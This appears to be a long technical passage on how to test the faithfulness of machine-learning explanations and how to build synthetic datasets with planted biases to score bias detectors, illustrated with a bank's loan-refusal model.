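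Developers can avoid retraining a model afterwards if they train it on changed inputs from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) calls an attribution faithful only if it predicts the effects of a stated family of changes within a stated tolerance and the model was trained on inputs with those changes. A bank that randomly blanked fields during training could later blank fields to test explanations of the network it uses. An outside auditor who receives a finished model doesn't have this option.

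### The choice of replacement

Even for a simple linear model, the best deletion ranking can depend on what the tester puts in place of a feature. Take the score 2a + b for an applicant with a = 1 and b = 5. Setting a to zero lowers the score by 2, and setting b to zero lowers it by 5, so the best ranking starts with b. If the tester instead subtracts a random amount that averages 0.5, the score falls on average by 1 for a and by 0.5 for b, so the best ranking starts with a. The plain gradient (2 for a, 1 for b) and the gradient multiplied by the input (2 for a, 5 for b) both describe the model correctly, but the first scores higher in the test with noise and the second scores higher in the test with zeros.

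Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove a general version of this result. For any linear model, filling with zeros favours Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input, among others, while uniform noise favours the plain gradient and SmoothGrad. (Their proof adds positive noise instead of subtracting it. Strictly, this reverses the order that gives the smallest deletion area, but the order still depends only on the gradient.)

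They then tested more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet photographs and 11 replacements, including zeros, the average colour, random noise and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly from one replacement to another. The ranking was just as unreliable on a vision transformer, which has a different architecture. The full study covered more than 20,000 explanations.

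Insertion gave much more stable rankings on the ResNet-50, but this was because, on average, 80% of the insertion score came from images that were far off-distribution. Insertion starts with an image made entirely of replacement pixels, so it favors methods that bring the network back to familiar images in the fewest steps. Most of the deletion score came from images still close to the training data. A stable ranking is therefore not enough to show that a score measures faithfulness. Earlier researchers had proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score as a remedy, but this didn't make the rankings stable.

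A good replacement would remove information without making the image strange. Picard and colleagues measured information loss by how far the network's output scores fell, and strangeness by the distance to the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. The standard replacements that removed more information also produced stranger images. Several were not neutral either, because the network confidently assigned a class to images that contained nothing else. Picard and colleagues propose a replacement image that they optimise until the signals entering the network's last layer are close to zero. It offers a better compromise between removing information and avoiding strange images, but every model needs its own, and the optimisation may not find the best one.

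*BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) offers more practical guidance for data in tables, such as the bank's, based on 1,350 experiments. If the tester removes features by inserting the same baseline values that SHAP or Integrated Gradients used, the test may favour the explainer whose baseline matches, so Hameed and colleagues vary the explainer's baseline and the test's baseline separately. Software also often stores a category such as housing status as separate yes-or-no columns for "owner" and "renter", and changing one column at a time can create an applicant who both owns and rents the same home. To prevent this, they add up the columns' attributions and then replace the whole category with another valid one.

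Hameed and colleagues draw three reference lines on each deletion curve. The first is the performance of a model trained on shuffled labels, which give it nothing useful to learn. If the tested model falls below that line, lost information can't fully explain the drop in performance. The second marks the point beyond which the explainer ranks real features no higher than noise, which they find by adding columns of random numbers to the data before training. The third is the curve for removing features in random order.

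### Comparing explanations with random ones

The random curve matters because removing almost anything tends to lower a model's score. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, make this comparison the centre of their method for language models. They keep the 20% of words that an explainer ranks highest, remove the rest, and compute how much of the model's original score survives:

retention = (s(R) − s(∅)) ÷ (s(x) − s(∅))

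Here s(x) is the score for the full text, s(R) for the retained words, and s(∅) for an empty text. They then repeat the calculation for 50 random sets of the same number of words. The explanation's win rate is the share of these sets that it beats.

In Basu and Chakraborty's worked example, a model gives the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a positivity score of 0.78 and an empty text 0.50, a difference of 0.28. The explanation highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive". Those two words alone score 0.72, which is 0.22 above the empty text, so the retention is 0.22 ÷ 0.28 = 0.79. This is higher than the retention for 46 of the 50 random pairs, a win rate of 92%. Basu and Chakraborty use a second removal method, retrieval infill, which replaces the other words with words from other texts. With this method, the score is 0.61, the retention is 0.39, and the win rate falls to 68%.

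A randomisation test converts the comparison into a p-value, which is low when random sets rarely do as well as the explanation:

p = (1 + number of random sets that do at least as well) ÷ (1 + number of random sets)

With 46 wins out of 50, p is 5 ÷ 51, or 0.098, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. Even a 92% win rate on a single phrase is therefore weak evidence, so judging an explainer requires many examples.

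Basu and Chakraborty compared attention weights with gradients in seven language models, each with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks with 500 examples per task. In e-SNLI, the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and IMDB consists of long film reviews. Some of the win rates appear below.

| Model, task and explainer | Other words deleted | Other words replaced |
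|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, e-SNLI, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
| Llama 3.2, IMDB, attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

For Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a tester who deleted words would narrowly prefer attention to gradients, while one who replaced words would find attention worse than random and prefer gradients by 41 points. Attention's win rate differs by 44 points between the two methods, the largest gap in the study. Most gaps are far smaller, with a median of 1.7 points among the short-text comparisons in which deletion gave the higher figure. In 5 of 28 comparisons for attention, changing the removal method moved the win rate across 55%, the lowest level that Basu and Chakraborty count as positive evidence. Without running both methods, a tester can't know whether the choice between them would reverse the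 verdict.

The random sets also revealed explanations that did worse than chance, which raw scores would have hidden. With deletion, this happened in 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and explainer, and 14 of the 18 involved gradients. Half of them had win rates between 45% and 50%, so many were only slightly worse than random. Basu and Chakraborty made a further 120 comparisons on the written reasoning steps of larger models. They compared their win-rate verdicts with comprehensiveness scores, which measure how much a prediction weakens when the supposed reasons are removed. The two disagreed 53 times, and in 49 of those cases comprehensiveness was favourable and the win rate was not. One model had a comprehensiveness of 0.95 on a set of common-sense questions, yet its highlighted steps beat only 19% of the random selections.

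Basu and Chakraborty treat agreement between removal methods as strong evidence and disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. They offer little support for the claim about agreement. Both methods gave a win rate of 0% in four cases where the explainer had picked words like "a", which fits the claim. But their examples of faithful explanations are mainly cases where both methods gave high win rates, so these examples cannot independently confirm that high win rates mean faithfulness.

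The removal methods also have to suit the model being tested. In a small test on GPT-2, an early language model, Basu and Chakraborty found that attention had a win rate of 12.9% when they replaced words with a placeholder for unknown words, compared with 59.8% when they deleted the words. They attribute the low figure to degenerate outputs, since models of this type can't handle the placeholder. Including such a method would add disagreement unrelated to the quality of the explanation.

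### Filling the gaps with a generative model

Testers of image classifiers can also fill the removed region with realistic content. In *Faithfulness Under the Distribution*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this with a diffusion model, which generates an image by refining random noise step by step. They point out that painting part of a photograph black may add evidence if the classifier has to tell black cats from white ones.

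The FUD method keeps the pixels that the explainer ranks highest, fills the rest with noise, and has a diffusion model complete the picture. A diffusion model given half a cat will probably draw the other half, so FUD also pushes the new pixels away from the class that the classifier originally predicted. The tester keeps fewer and fewer of the original pixels and records the classifier's confidence each time. An explainer scores better if the confidence stays high as more of the original pixels are removed.

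Zhu and colleagues ran FUD on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with 11 explainers and two classifiers. For ResNet-50, a detector of off-distribution images scored 0.90 on the images from insertion and deletion and 0.69 on those from FUD, where 1 means perfect detection and 0.5 means guessing. FUD also produced smoother confidence curves. Integrated Gradients rose from 0.22 to 0.69 on a measure that equals 1 when confidence falls at every step.

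FUD's images are therefore more realistic, though the detector can still partly distinguish them from real photographs. Neither result shows that FUD ranks explainers more correctly. Zhu and colleagues also report that FUD's images score much higher on similarity than images made by deletion (0.75 against 0.27, where 1 means identical to the reference image). But a generator that perfectly restored the original photograph would score 1 even though it had removed nothing.

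Picard and colleagues describe how the generator used to fill in removed parts of an image can distort the result. In one example, a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, and an explainer correctly highlights the snow. When the tester removes the snow, the generator fills the gap with more snow because the rest of the image is a winter scene. The classifier's confidence stays high, so the correct explanation fails the test. In another, one explainer selects random pixels and another selects a structured region, but the generator reconstructs nearly the same picture from both, so both get the same deletion score.

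FUD's push away from the predicted class should reduce the snow problem, because the snow is evidence for that class. But because the push follows the classifier's own gradients, it can create unrecognisable patterns that lower the classifier's confidence. Zhu and colleagues give this adversarial effect as one reason for not running the test on unimportant features. Their experiments also use a separate pretrained classifier to steer the generator, so a FUD score may reflect that classifier and the generator as well as the model under test.

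A tester can estimate the generator's contribution by keeping random pixels instead of the highlighted ones, and by repeating the test with a different generator. If random pixels preserve nearly as much confidence as the highlighted ones, the generator is probably supplying much of the evidence. These checks add to the running time, since FUD takes a few seconds per image at each step, while ordinary deletion is almost instantaneous.

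### Penalising large explanations

Explanations can score well on sufficiency simply by highlighting too much, because an explanation that covers the whole image always preserves the prediction. Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, propose a score called MSI that subtracts a penalty for size. The tester first chooses a threshold that divides the image into highlighted pixels and the rest. Then

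separation = accuracy with only the highlighted pixels − accuracy with only the rest

curve gap = average accuracy while adding the highlighted pixels − average accuracy while deleting them

MSI = ½ × (separation + curve gap) − share of the image highlighted

Separation is high when the highlighted pixels are sufficient for the prediction and the rest of the image is not, so the highlighted pixels are also necessary. If either of two regions is sufficient on its own, an explanation that shows only one of them has a separation near zero, so explanations that include both score higher under MSI.

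Singh and colleagues illustrate the score with two explanations of the same image of a handwritten digit. They get almost equal insertion and deletion scores, but their MSI scores are 0.617 and −0.019. The difference comes entirely from the penalty for highlighting more of the image. The explanations highlight 25% and 89% of the image, and they score 0.864 and 0.868 before the penalty is subtracted. The penalty is reasonable if the network ignores most of the image. But if the network uses the whole background, the larger explanation is the faithful one, and it still gets the lower score. Singh and colleagues say MSI agrees better with human intuitions about good explanations, which is partly an argument about plausibility.

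The results also depend on the threshold, and Singh and colleagues suggest choosing the one that gives the highest MSI for each model and dataset. A tester who does this should choose the threshold on separate images, or the score will be too favourable. Their own explainer, LAX, is trained on an approximation of the same objective. On synthetic digits, LAX scored 0.582 and the best of five established methods scored 0.128. LAX also did best on the older scores for these digits. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, it still had the highest MSI, but Grad-CAM, a widely used gradient method, did better on deletion, scoring 0.384 against LAX's 0.581 (lower is better).

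Comparing explanations of equal size avoids having to decide how much to penalize each extra pixel. ICE does this for words by using random sets of the same size as the explanation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) adjusts scores for the amount of information that each attribution is expected to remove, so that methods whose values are spread differently can be compared more fairly.

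### What to fix and what to report

Suppose the bank wants to know whether the two factors in each notice affect the network's score more than other pairs do. It draws a random sample of 400 refused applicants, replaces the two named factors, and counts how many of the other pairs cause a smaller fall. With ten factors there are only 44 other pairs, so the bank can try them all instead of sampling. Its results might look like this:

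| Replacement | Average win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Averages among applicants who only just passed | 81% | 78–84% |
| Both values from a randomly chosen real applicant | 66% | 63–69% |

The bank can compute the intervals by bootstrapping: drawing 400 applicants from the sample many times, with repeats allowed, and seeing how much the average varies. These intervals cover only the uncertainty from sampling applicants. The 15-point gap between the replacements is much larger, so a bank that published only "81%, plus or minus 3" would leave out its main source of uncertainty. The higher figure may also overrate the explainer if the explainer uses a profile near the approval threshold as its own baseline.

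The bank's written statement already specifies the claim and one set of replacement values. Before the test, the bank should add a second removal method, the random explanations it will use for comparison, how it will calculate the interval, and what it will conclude if the removal methods disagree. It should then report the results for every replacement. This explainer passes if the rule requires the whole interval to be above 60% for both replacements, but fails if the rule requires 70%, even though it would have passed one of the two tests.

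## Scoring explanations on unaltered data, and testing the scores themselves

The bank's two replacement methods gave different win rates, and neither is clearly right. A tester can avoid choosing a replacement by using only applications that people submitted. Rawal and colleagues do this with AXE, which scores an explanation by how well its top-ranked features predict the model's output.

### How AXE works

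Rawal and colleagues derive AXE from three principles for scoring explanations of single predictions:

- **Local contextualization:** a score should not always favour the same explanation for every input, because a model can behave differently in different cases.
- **Model relativism:** a score should not always favour the same explanation when the model changes.
- **On-manifold evaluation:** a score should not depend on how the model treats inputs unlike the real data. (The "manifold" is the region where real data lie.)

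Scores that compare explanations with ground truth violate the first two principles. Several of them check only the order and signs of the values in an explanation. For a linear model with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, they give the maximum score to any explanation with two positive numbers of which the first is larger. The same explanations would get the maximum score if the weights were 0.99 and 0.01, which makes the second input nearly irrelevant, or 0.99 and 0.98, which makes it nearly as important as the first. The prediction-gap scores, PGI and PGU, violate the third principle because they add noise to the inputs.

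AXE needs a dataset, the model's yes-or-no output for each case, and an explanation for each case. For one applicant, the tester

1. takes the n features with the largest attributions, ignoring their signs,
2. finds the k other applicants who are closest on those features alone,
3. predicts this applicant's outcome from the model's outputs for those neighbours, and
4. checks the prediction against the model's actual output.

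The AXE score for the whole dataset is the share of applicants for whom this procedure recovers the network's output. Step 3 uses the network's decisions, not whether people repaid their loans, so a faithful explanation of a bad model can still score well. If two applicants' explanations name different features, the procedure chooses their neighbours using different features.

For the diabetes patient whose four explanations conflicted, Rawal and colleagues set n to 4 and k to 5. SHAP scored 1.0, Integrated Gradients 0.8, LIME 0.6 and the plain gradient 0.4. Each of the five neighbouring patients accounts for 0.2 of the score, so SHAP's lead over Integrated Gradients comes from a single patient.

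### An example with two features

Rawal and colleagues illustrate the method with artificial data in four clusters of 5,000 points, centred at (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 if the first feature is above zero and ignores the second. They score two explanations of its output at the point (2, 2).

If the explanation names the first feature, the nearest points on that feature come from the clusters at (2, 2) and (2, −2). The model outputs 1 for all of them, so the score is about 1.0. If the explanation names the second feature, the nearest points come from (2, 2) and (−2, 2). The model outputs 1 for only about half of them, so the score is about 0.5. The correct explanation scored higher for values of k between 1 and 10,000. PGI again separated the two explanations only when the noise was wide enough to put many of the altered points off-distribution.

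In a larger experiment on four standard datasets, k values of 1, 3, 5 and 9 also gave broadly similar results. The choice of n matters more, because at n = 1 only the top feature counts, and at the maximum n every explanation selects all the features and gets the same score. Rawal and colleagues therefore suggest computing AXE for every n and reporting the area under the curve.

A score of 0.5 indicates a useless explanation only when the two outputs are equally common. If the bank's network refuses 90% of applicants, a feature that has nothing to do with its decisions still predicts about 82% of them with one neighbour (0.9² + 0.1²) and close to 90% with many. A tester who reports an AXE score of 0.88 should report the score of a random explanation beside it. The features also need a common scale. Otherwise, a difference of a few hundred dollars in income would outweigh a difference of 20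 years in the same job.

### Models that hide what they use

Rawal and colleagues then tested AXE on ten models for which LIME or SHAP gives misleading explanations. On realistic inputs, each model uses a protected attribute to make its predictions, which is sex in the credit models and race in the criminal-justice models. On the artificial inputs that the explainer generates, the model instead uses one or two harmless features, called foils, so the explainer ranks a foil as the most important feature.

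For each model, the test compared true explanations, which put the protected attribute first, with explanations that put a foil first. A score passed if its average was higher for the true explanations than for those naming any foil. This rule leaves out explanations that name another feature as irrelevant as the foils. The published averages also include those explanations, so a stricter rule that counts them is easy to apply.

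| Score | Models on which the true explanation beat every foil | Models on which it beat every alternative |
|---|---|---|
| AXE | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| PGI | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10, with one tie |
| PGU | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |

AXE scored true explanations much higher (0.955 to 1.000) than those naming a foil (0.680 to 0.765). On one of the credit models, PGI gave the foil 0.148 and the protected attribute only 0.032, so a tester relying on PGI would have accepted the false explanation.

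Rawal and colleagues attribute the failures to these scores' similarity to the explainers, since PGI's random noise closely resembles the cloud of points that LIME uses. This account doesn't fit the pattern of failures very well, because PGI failed on one of the five models that mislead LIME and on two of the five that mislead SHAP. A simpler explanation is that all of these methods run the model on unrealistic inputs, where it behaves differently.

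The test is also about as favourable to AXE as it could be, because each model relies on a single attribute, and that attribute alone is enough to predict nearly every output. The ten models come from only three datasets, so they aren't ten independent trials.

### Features that move together

AXE measures whether a feature predicts the output, not whether the model uses it. Suppose the bank's network refuses everyone from one half of the city's postcodes and approves everyone else. It ignores the branch where the customer applied, but for 95% of customers the branch is in the same half as their postcode. An explanation that names postcode scores 1.0. One that names the branch scores about 0.91 with one neighbour and 0.95 with five, although it is false for every customer.

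AXE can even score a feature the network ignores above one it uses. Suppose the network refuses applicants who have at least two of three warning signs, and each sign is independently present in half of the applicants. Any one sign recovers 75% of the decisions. An old credit rating that the network ignores, but that happens to agree with 90% of its decisions, recovers up to 90%. At n = 1, AXE therefore scores the false explanation, which names the credit rating, above one that names a warning sign. Raising n to 3 corrects the error, since the three signs together recover every decision, but it would not help much in the example of postcode and branch.

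Such correlations are common in lending. *Explainability in machine learning* (2026), from the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, gives the example of loan amount and monthly repayment. It notes that people who use explainers often overlook textbook warnings about correlated inputs.

Neither the AXE paper nor its follow-up addresses this problem, but the AXE paper's stated aim suggests a reply. In user studies, explanations were useful when they helped people predict what a model would do, and the branch does help people predict this network's decisions. That is a reasonable defence if the reader is a loan adviser who wants to know which customers are likely to get a loan. But a notice of refusal must name the factors the lender actually considered, and a notice that named "branch" would be false.

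In the follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) make the bolder claim that AXE "can determine when protected attributes are used to make predictions". It can't do so in general, because of the correlation problem. If a network ignores sex but uses an input that matches it in 95% of cases, an explanation naming sex can score 0.95, and the bank could be falsely accused.

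A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions, possibly in different ways. The follow-up argues that explanations should differ when two such models work differently inside, and should agree when the models differ only on unrealistic inputs. It reports no new experiment, only the same ten-model test. That test supports the claim about when explanations should agree, because the disguised models differ from plainly discriminatory ones only on unrealistic inputs.

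AXE can't satisfy the first half because it uses only the dataset, the model's outputs and the explanations. If one network uses postcode, another uses branch, and their outputs are identical on every case in the dataset, any explanation gets the same AXE score for both. Rawal and colleagues say that AXE can distinguish models in a Rashomon set "that make different predictions". This is correct, but it leaves out models that make the same predictions, where an explanation would be most useful.

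A tester can sometimes solve the problem without altering any data, by looking at cases where the two features disagree. Among 1,000 applicants, about 50 have a postcode and a branch in different halves of the city. If the network uses postcode, its decision follows the postcode in all 50. When the tester scores the explanations on these 50 applicants alone, with neighbours from the full dataset, the one naming postcode still gets 1.0, while the one naming the branch falls almost to zero. In practice the 50 may be unusual in other ways, for instance because many have recently moved, so the tester would have to compare them with otherwise similar applicants. If the two features never disagree, real data cannot show which one the network uses.

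The tester must then change one feature without the other, which produces the unrealistic inputs that AXE avoids. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) describes an experiment to measure how unrealistic these inputs are. The experiment starts with two features with a correlation of 0.95 and compares adding independent noise to each feature with adding noise that preserves the correlation. An altered point counts as low-density if it lies in a sparser region than 90% of a separate sample of realistic points.

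The tester has to trade realistic data against learning which feature matters. If each feature has a standard deviation of 1, the difference between the two has a standard deviation of only 0.32. Independent noise half as wide as the data changes that difference by an amount with a standard deviation of 0.71, so it creates many combinations that almost never occur. For noise that preserves the correlation, the figure is only 0.16. The resulting points look realistic, but both features move together, so the test reveals little about their separate effects. The paper also counts rare points separately from impossible ones. Someone aged 60 with six months in their job is unusual, while someone aged 25 with 30 years in the same job can't exist.

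### Comparing a score's results with chance

Made-up cases with known answers revealed AXE's weakness, and testers can check any other score the same way. Random explanations are the easiest to produce, and a sound score should be lower for them than for a good explainer's output.

Rawal and colleagues included a random explainer alongside six real ones in experiments on four datasets. PGI and PGU ranked it particularly high, and none of the eight older scores reliably distinguished it from the real explainers. Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, applied a similar check to explanations that describe an image classifier in terms of visual concepts, such as stripes or wheels. Earlier measures did not rate random concepts as less faithful than real ones. Their own measure, SURF, fits a simple substitute model to the explanation and records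 how badly that model predicts the original model's outputs. Many leading methods produced concepts that looked sensible but did not reproduce the original model's predictions.

A tester can also compare each explanation with random ones, as ICE does, but this means running the test again for each random one. *Evaluate with the Inverse* (2025) proposes comparing the ranking with its reverse instead, which takes only one extra run. The two orders in the earlier loan example were the reverse of each other, and the gap of 0.24 between their deletion areas shows that the order mattered for this applicant. But a ranking only slightly better than average usually beats its reverse, so a positive gap doesn't show that an explanation is good.

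### Checking whether explanations depend on the model

Adebayo and colleagues introduced another check in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). As DFKI describes it, the tester replaces the network's weights with random numbers, either all at once or layer by layer, then explains the same input again and measures how similar the two explanations are. Randomizing all the weights erases everything the network learned, so an explanation that stays the same can't have described what it learned. An edge detector fails this check because its output doesn't depend on the weights.

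Testers usually compare heatmaps using a correlation or SSIM, a standard measure of how alike two images look. DEEL's *Model Randomization Metric* documents a version of the test in an open-source toolkit. This version reports a correlation from −1 to 1, and lower values count as better. By default, it randomises a quarter of the layers, starting from the output.

A low correlation is not enough to validate an explainer. A program that returned new random numbers each time would pass, because its correlation would be near zero. Noise and the choice of similarity measure can also affect the result for a real explainer. *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposes two repairs. Smooth MPRT reduces the effect of noise by averaging over samples. Efficient MPRT replaces the direct comparison of the two explanations with a measure of how much more complex the explanation becomes once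 all the weights are random. The reasoning is that a trained network is expected to concentrate on a few features, whereas a random one isn't.

Generalised Explanation Faithfulness (GEF) extends the idea from a single drastic change to a graded comparison. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Methods via Geometric Alignment of Functional Distortions*, score an explainer by how closely changes in its explanations match changes in the model. Suppose three distortions of a network have small, medium and large effects on what it computes. An explainer is well aligned if its explanations change by correspondingly small, medium and large amounts. An explainer whose explanations change completely every time might pass the randomisation test but would score poorly on GEF.

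The geometric part of the method concerns how to measure small and large changes. A neural network stretches some directions and compresses others, so two steps of equal length can have very different effects on what it computes. Hedström and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations ignored this and so misjudged how far a model or an explanation had moved. GEF needs no cut-off value, and they intend it to replace the separate perturbation scores used for different tasks. They used it on text, images and tables to compare local linear explainers with three very different kinds of method: pictures of what a network responds to, explanations written by language models, and sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate features. AXE covers only feature attributions for data in tables.

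But an explainer can respond correctly to changes in the model and still give wrong explanations. Suppose a programming error swaps the labels for income and debt in every explanation, so the bank sends every applicant the wrong reasons. When the network changes, the attributions still change by exactly as much as they would without the error, so the explainer scores as well as the correct version on both randomisation and alignment.

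### Reliability from case to case

A score may also be too inconsistent to use. Tomsett and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2020). They used scores to rank the explainers on each image, then checked whether the rankings agreed, using methods psychologists use to measure agreement between judges. The rankings often differed from image to image and depended on settings such as the value that replaced the deleted pixels.

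An average score supports fewer conclusions when the higher-scoring explainer varies from case to case. Suppose explainer A scores higher than explainer B for 240 of the bank's 400 applicants. If the two were equally good, a result this lopsided would be very unlikely (it is four standard deviations from an even split), so the bank has good reason to prefer A overall. But B still scores higher for 40% of applicants, and the bank can't tell whether B explained those decisions better or the score was noisy. The bank can therefore use the result to choose software, but not to choose between two explanations for one applicant.

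Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a score that never changes is perfectly stable. *SIFT* (2026) deals with this problem for detectors that judge whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful. It requires a detector's verdict to stay the same after harmless changes to the text, and to move in the right direction after changes that make faithful reasoning unfaithful or the reverse. Independent auditors have to confirm that these latter changes really had that effect. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two success rates, multiplied by the share of cases that the detector covers. If a detector withstands 90% of the harmless changes, responds correctly to 60% of the real ones and covers 80% of cases, it scores

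0.8 × (2 × 0.9 × 0.6) ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 0.58

A detector that always gave the same verdict would score zero, because it would miss every real change.

### The minimum before using a score

The most direct way to test a score is to apply it to pairs of explanations, one known to be right and one known to be wrong, and count how often it ranks the right one higher. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, do this for explanations that language models write. They edit a model to change what it relies on, then pair an explanation that fits the edited model with one that doesn't. For tabular data, the tester can use a simple model whose inputs are all known, such as a rule that uses only income and debt.

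People's opinions of which explanations look good can't replace such pairs. Basu and Chakraborty found almost no correlation (absolute value below 0.04) between their faithfulness results and human plausibility.

Before the bank relies on any score, the score should pass at least these three checks:

| Requirement | Test | Result that should stop the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Random explanations score worse than good ones | Score a good explainer and a random one on the same applicants | The random explainer does about as well |
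| The score changes when the model changes | Keep an explanation fixed and replace the model with one that uses other features | The explanation keeps its high score |
| Known good explanations score higher than known bad ones | Use models whose inputs are known, and include bad explanations that name a correlated but unused feature | The score often favours the bad explanation |

The number of pairs also matters. Random guessing would get at least 15 of 20 pairs right about 2% of the time, so 15 out of 20 is reasonable evidence that a score does better than chance, though the score still gets a quarter of the pairs wrong.

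The difficulty of detecting the bad explanations matters more. AXE would easily pass the last check if every bad explanation named an irrelevant feature, as the foils did in the ten-model test. It would have difficulty detecting bad explanations that named the branch instead of the postcode. If the bank's data contain many such pairs, the bank can use AXE to find features that predict the network's decisions, but it needs another test before telling an applicant that one of those features was a reason for the refusal.

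## Building tests with a planted bias and scoring detectors on them

Testers can give a bias detector an answer key by building a bias into data or a model on purpose and checking whether the detector finds it. The work has five steps:

1. Choose the bias and where it enters: the recorded outcomes, the measurements of applicants, the sampling, or the rule that turns a score into a decision.
2. Set its strength, preferably at several levels, to find the weakest bias that the detector can still catch.
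3. Build negative controls, which come from the same process with the bias set to zero.
4. Confirm that the bias took hold, using a measurement that doesn't depend on the detector.
5. Run the detector blind, so that its operator doesn't know which cases contain a bias.

Choosing which bias to plant is partly a moral decision. Suppose women in the bank's data earn less than men and therefore repay less often. A model that approves fewer women reflects the data accurately. *Bias on Demand* (Baumann, Castelnovo and colleagues, 2023) contrasts two views of measured differences between groups. Under "What You See Is What You Get", they are a fair basis for decisions. Under "We are All Equal", they are a sign of biased measurement. If the tester and the detector's developer hold different views, an apparent miss may only be a disagreement about definitions, so the tester should write down which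 view the answer key assumes.

### A generator with adjustable biases

Baumann and colleagues wrote a program that creates artificial people with biases of chosen types and strengths. In a lending example, A is the group (0 for men, 1 for women), R is a resource such as salary, Q is a zone of the city, S is a hidden score, and Y is 1 if the person repays. The equations are

A = 1 with probability p, otherwise 0

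R = N₁ − h_R·A

Q = a whole number from 0 to K, drawn from a binomial distribution with probability sigmoid(h_Q·A − c·R)

S = a·R − b·Q − h_Y·A + N₂

Y = 1 if S is above a cut-off, otherwise 0

N₁ and N₂ are random numbers that make people differ, and the sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. The three h values set the strength of historical bias, which exists in the world before anyone collects data. Measurement bias enters afterwards, when someone records the data:

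recorded R = R − m_R·A + noise

recorded S = S − m_Y·A + noise

recorded Y = 1 if recorded S is above the cut-off, otherwise 0

The cut-off is the average recorded score of the whole population. To create sampling bias, the program either removes women from the data at random or keeps only those with the lowest R.

In the experiments in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025), half the people are women, N₁ averages 6, and Q averages 1.5 and doesn't depend on salary (c = 0). The weights are a = 1 and b = 2, so without any bias the average score is 6 − 3 = 3. Each dataset has 100,000 people, and a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, is trained on two thirds of them. With every bias set to zero, the forest predicts 86% of outcomes correctly and approves 43% of each group.

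Setting h_R to 2 lowers women's average salary from 6 to 4 and their average score from 3 to 1, which moves the cut-off to 2. If a man and a woman both draw N₁ = 5, live in zone 1 and have no other good or bad luck, his score is 5 − 2 = 3 and he repays, while hers is 3 − 2 = 1 and she defaults. Across the whole population, the equations give repayment rates of about 53% for men and 37% for women, compared with 45% for both groups without bias. The ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.69. The men's rate rises only because the cut-off is an average that includes the women's lower scores. A tester could avoid this side effect by fixing the cut-off in advance.

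The strength at which a bias is planted is a poor measure of its effect. When Baumann and colleagues planted historical bias on the city zone, the unfairness stopped growing at a strength of about 4, because the zone has a maximum value, K, and a stronger bias can't raise it further. A tester who wants mild, medium and severe cases should define them by the resulting gap between the groups.

Other generators are more complex but more realistic. *Simulating Biases for Interpretable Fairness in Offline and Online Classifiers* (Inácio, Kokkinogenis and colleagues, 2025) simulates a loan application process with two groups and controllable biases. *fAux* (2022) joins real, unbiased datasets in a deliberately biased way, which keeps the noise and irregular relationships of real data. A single setting between 0 and 1 controls how strongly the outcome depends on the protected attribute.

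### Biases that a trained model doesn't pass on

A model trained on biased data may not reproduce that bias in its decisions. Baumann and colleagues' experiments show that whether it does depends strongly on where the bias enters the data and on whether the model has access to the protected attribute.

| Planted bias | What the trained model does |
|---|---|
| Historical bias on salary | Treats the groups unequally, whether or not it sees the group |
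| Historical bias on repayment | Treats the groups unequally if it sees the group; approves them at equal rates if it doesn't |
| Measurement bias on salary | Shows no added unfairness if it sees the group; becomes unfair if it doesn't |
| Measurement bias on repayment | Is unfair by the true outcomes if it sees the group; treats the groups equally if it doesn't |
| Women removed at random | Treats the groups equally, except when almost no women remain |
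| Only poorer women kept | Treats the groups unequally |

The third row is the easiest to get wrong. Suppose the records understate every woman's salary by 2. A model that is given the applicant's sex can learn to add the 2 back, which makes its decisions about as fair as if the records were correct. A detector should then flag the dataset, but flagging the model would be a false alarm. If the developers remove sex from the inputs, as many do to prevent discrimination, the model can no longer correct for the error and starts to disadvantage women. Each planted case therefore needs separate correct answers for the data and the model.

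Biased outcomes cause a different problem. Baumann and colleagues imagine bank clerks who give men more time to pay, which makes men's records look better although men are no more creditworthy than women. A model trained on those records learns to favour men if the applicant's sex is an input. Without that input it can't, because no other input in this experiment differs between men and women. If the bank keeps sex as an input and equalises error rates using the recorded outcomes, the model will look fair on those outcomes but still be unfair on the true ones. A real bank never sees the true outcomes, but a tester who generates the data does, and can check whether a detector wrongly rates the model as fair.

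*ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which reuses this generator, points out that historical and measurement bias on the outcome are mathematically equivalent in it. They represent different causes, such as real hardship and careless records, but leave the same pattern in the data, so no detector can distinguish them. A tester can score a detector on whether it finds this bias but should not penalize it for naming the wrong cause.

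Baumann also describes a harder case, in which clerks are stricter with low-paid women and more lenient with well-paid ones. The two effects partly cancel in the overall figures, so a detector that compares only group averages could miss most of the bias. A test set would not reveal this weakness if every planted bias pushed a whole group in one direction.

### Controls, confirmation and blinding

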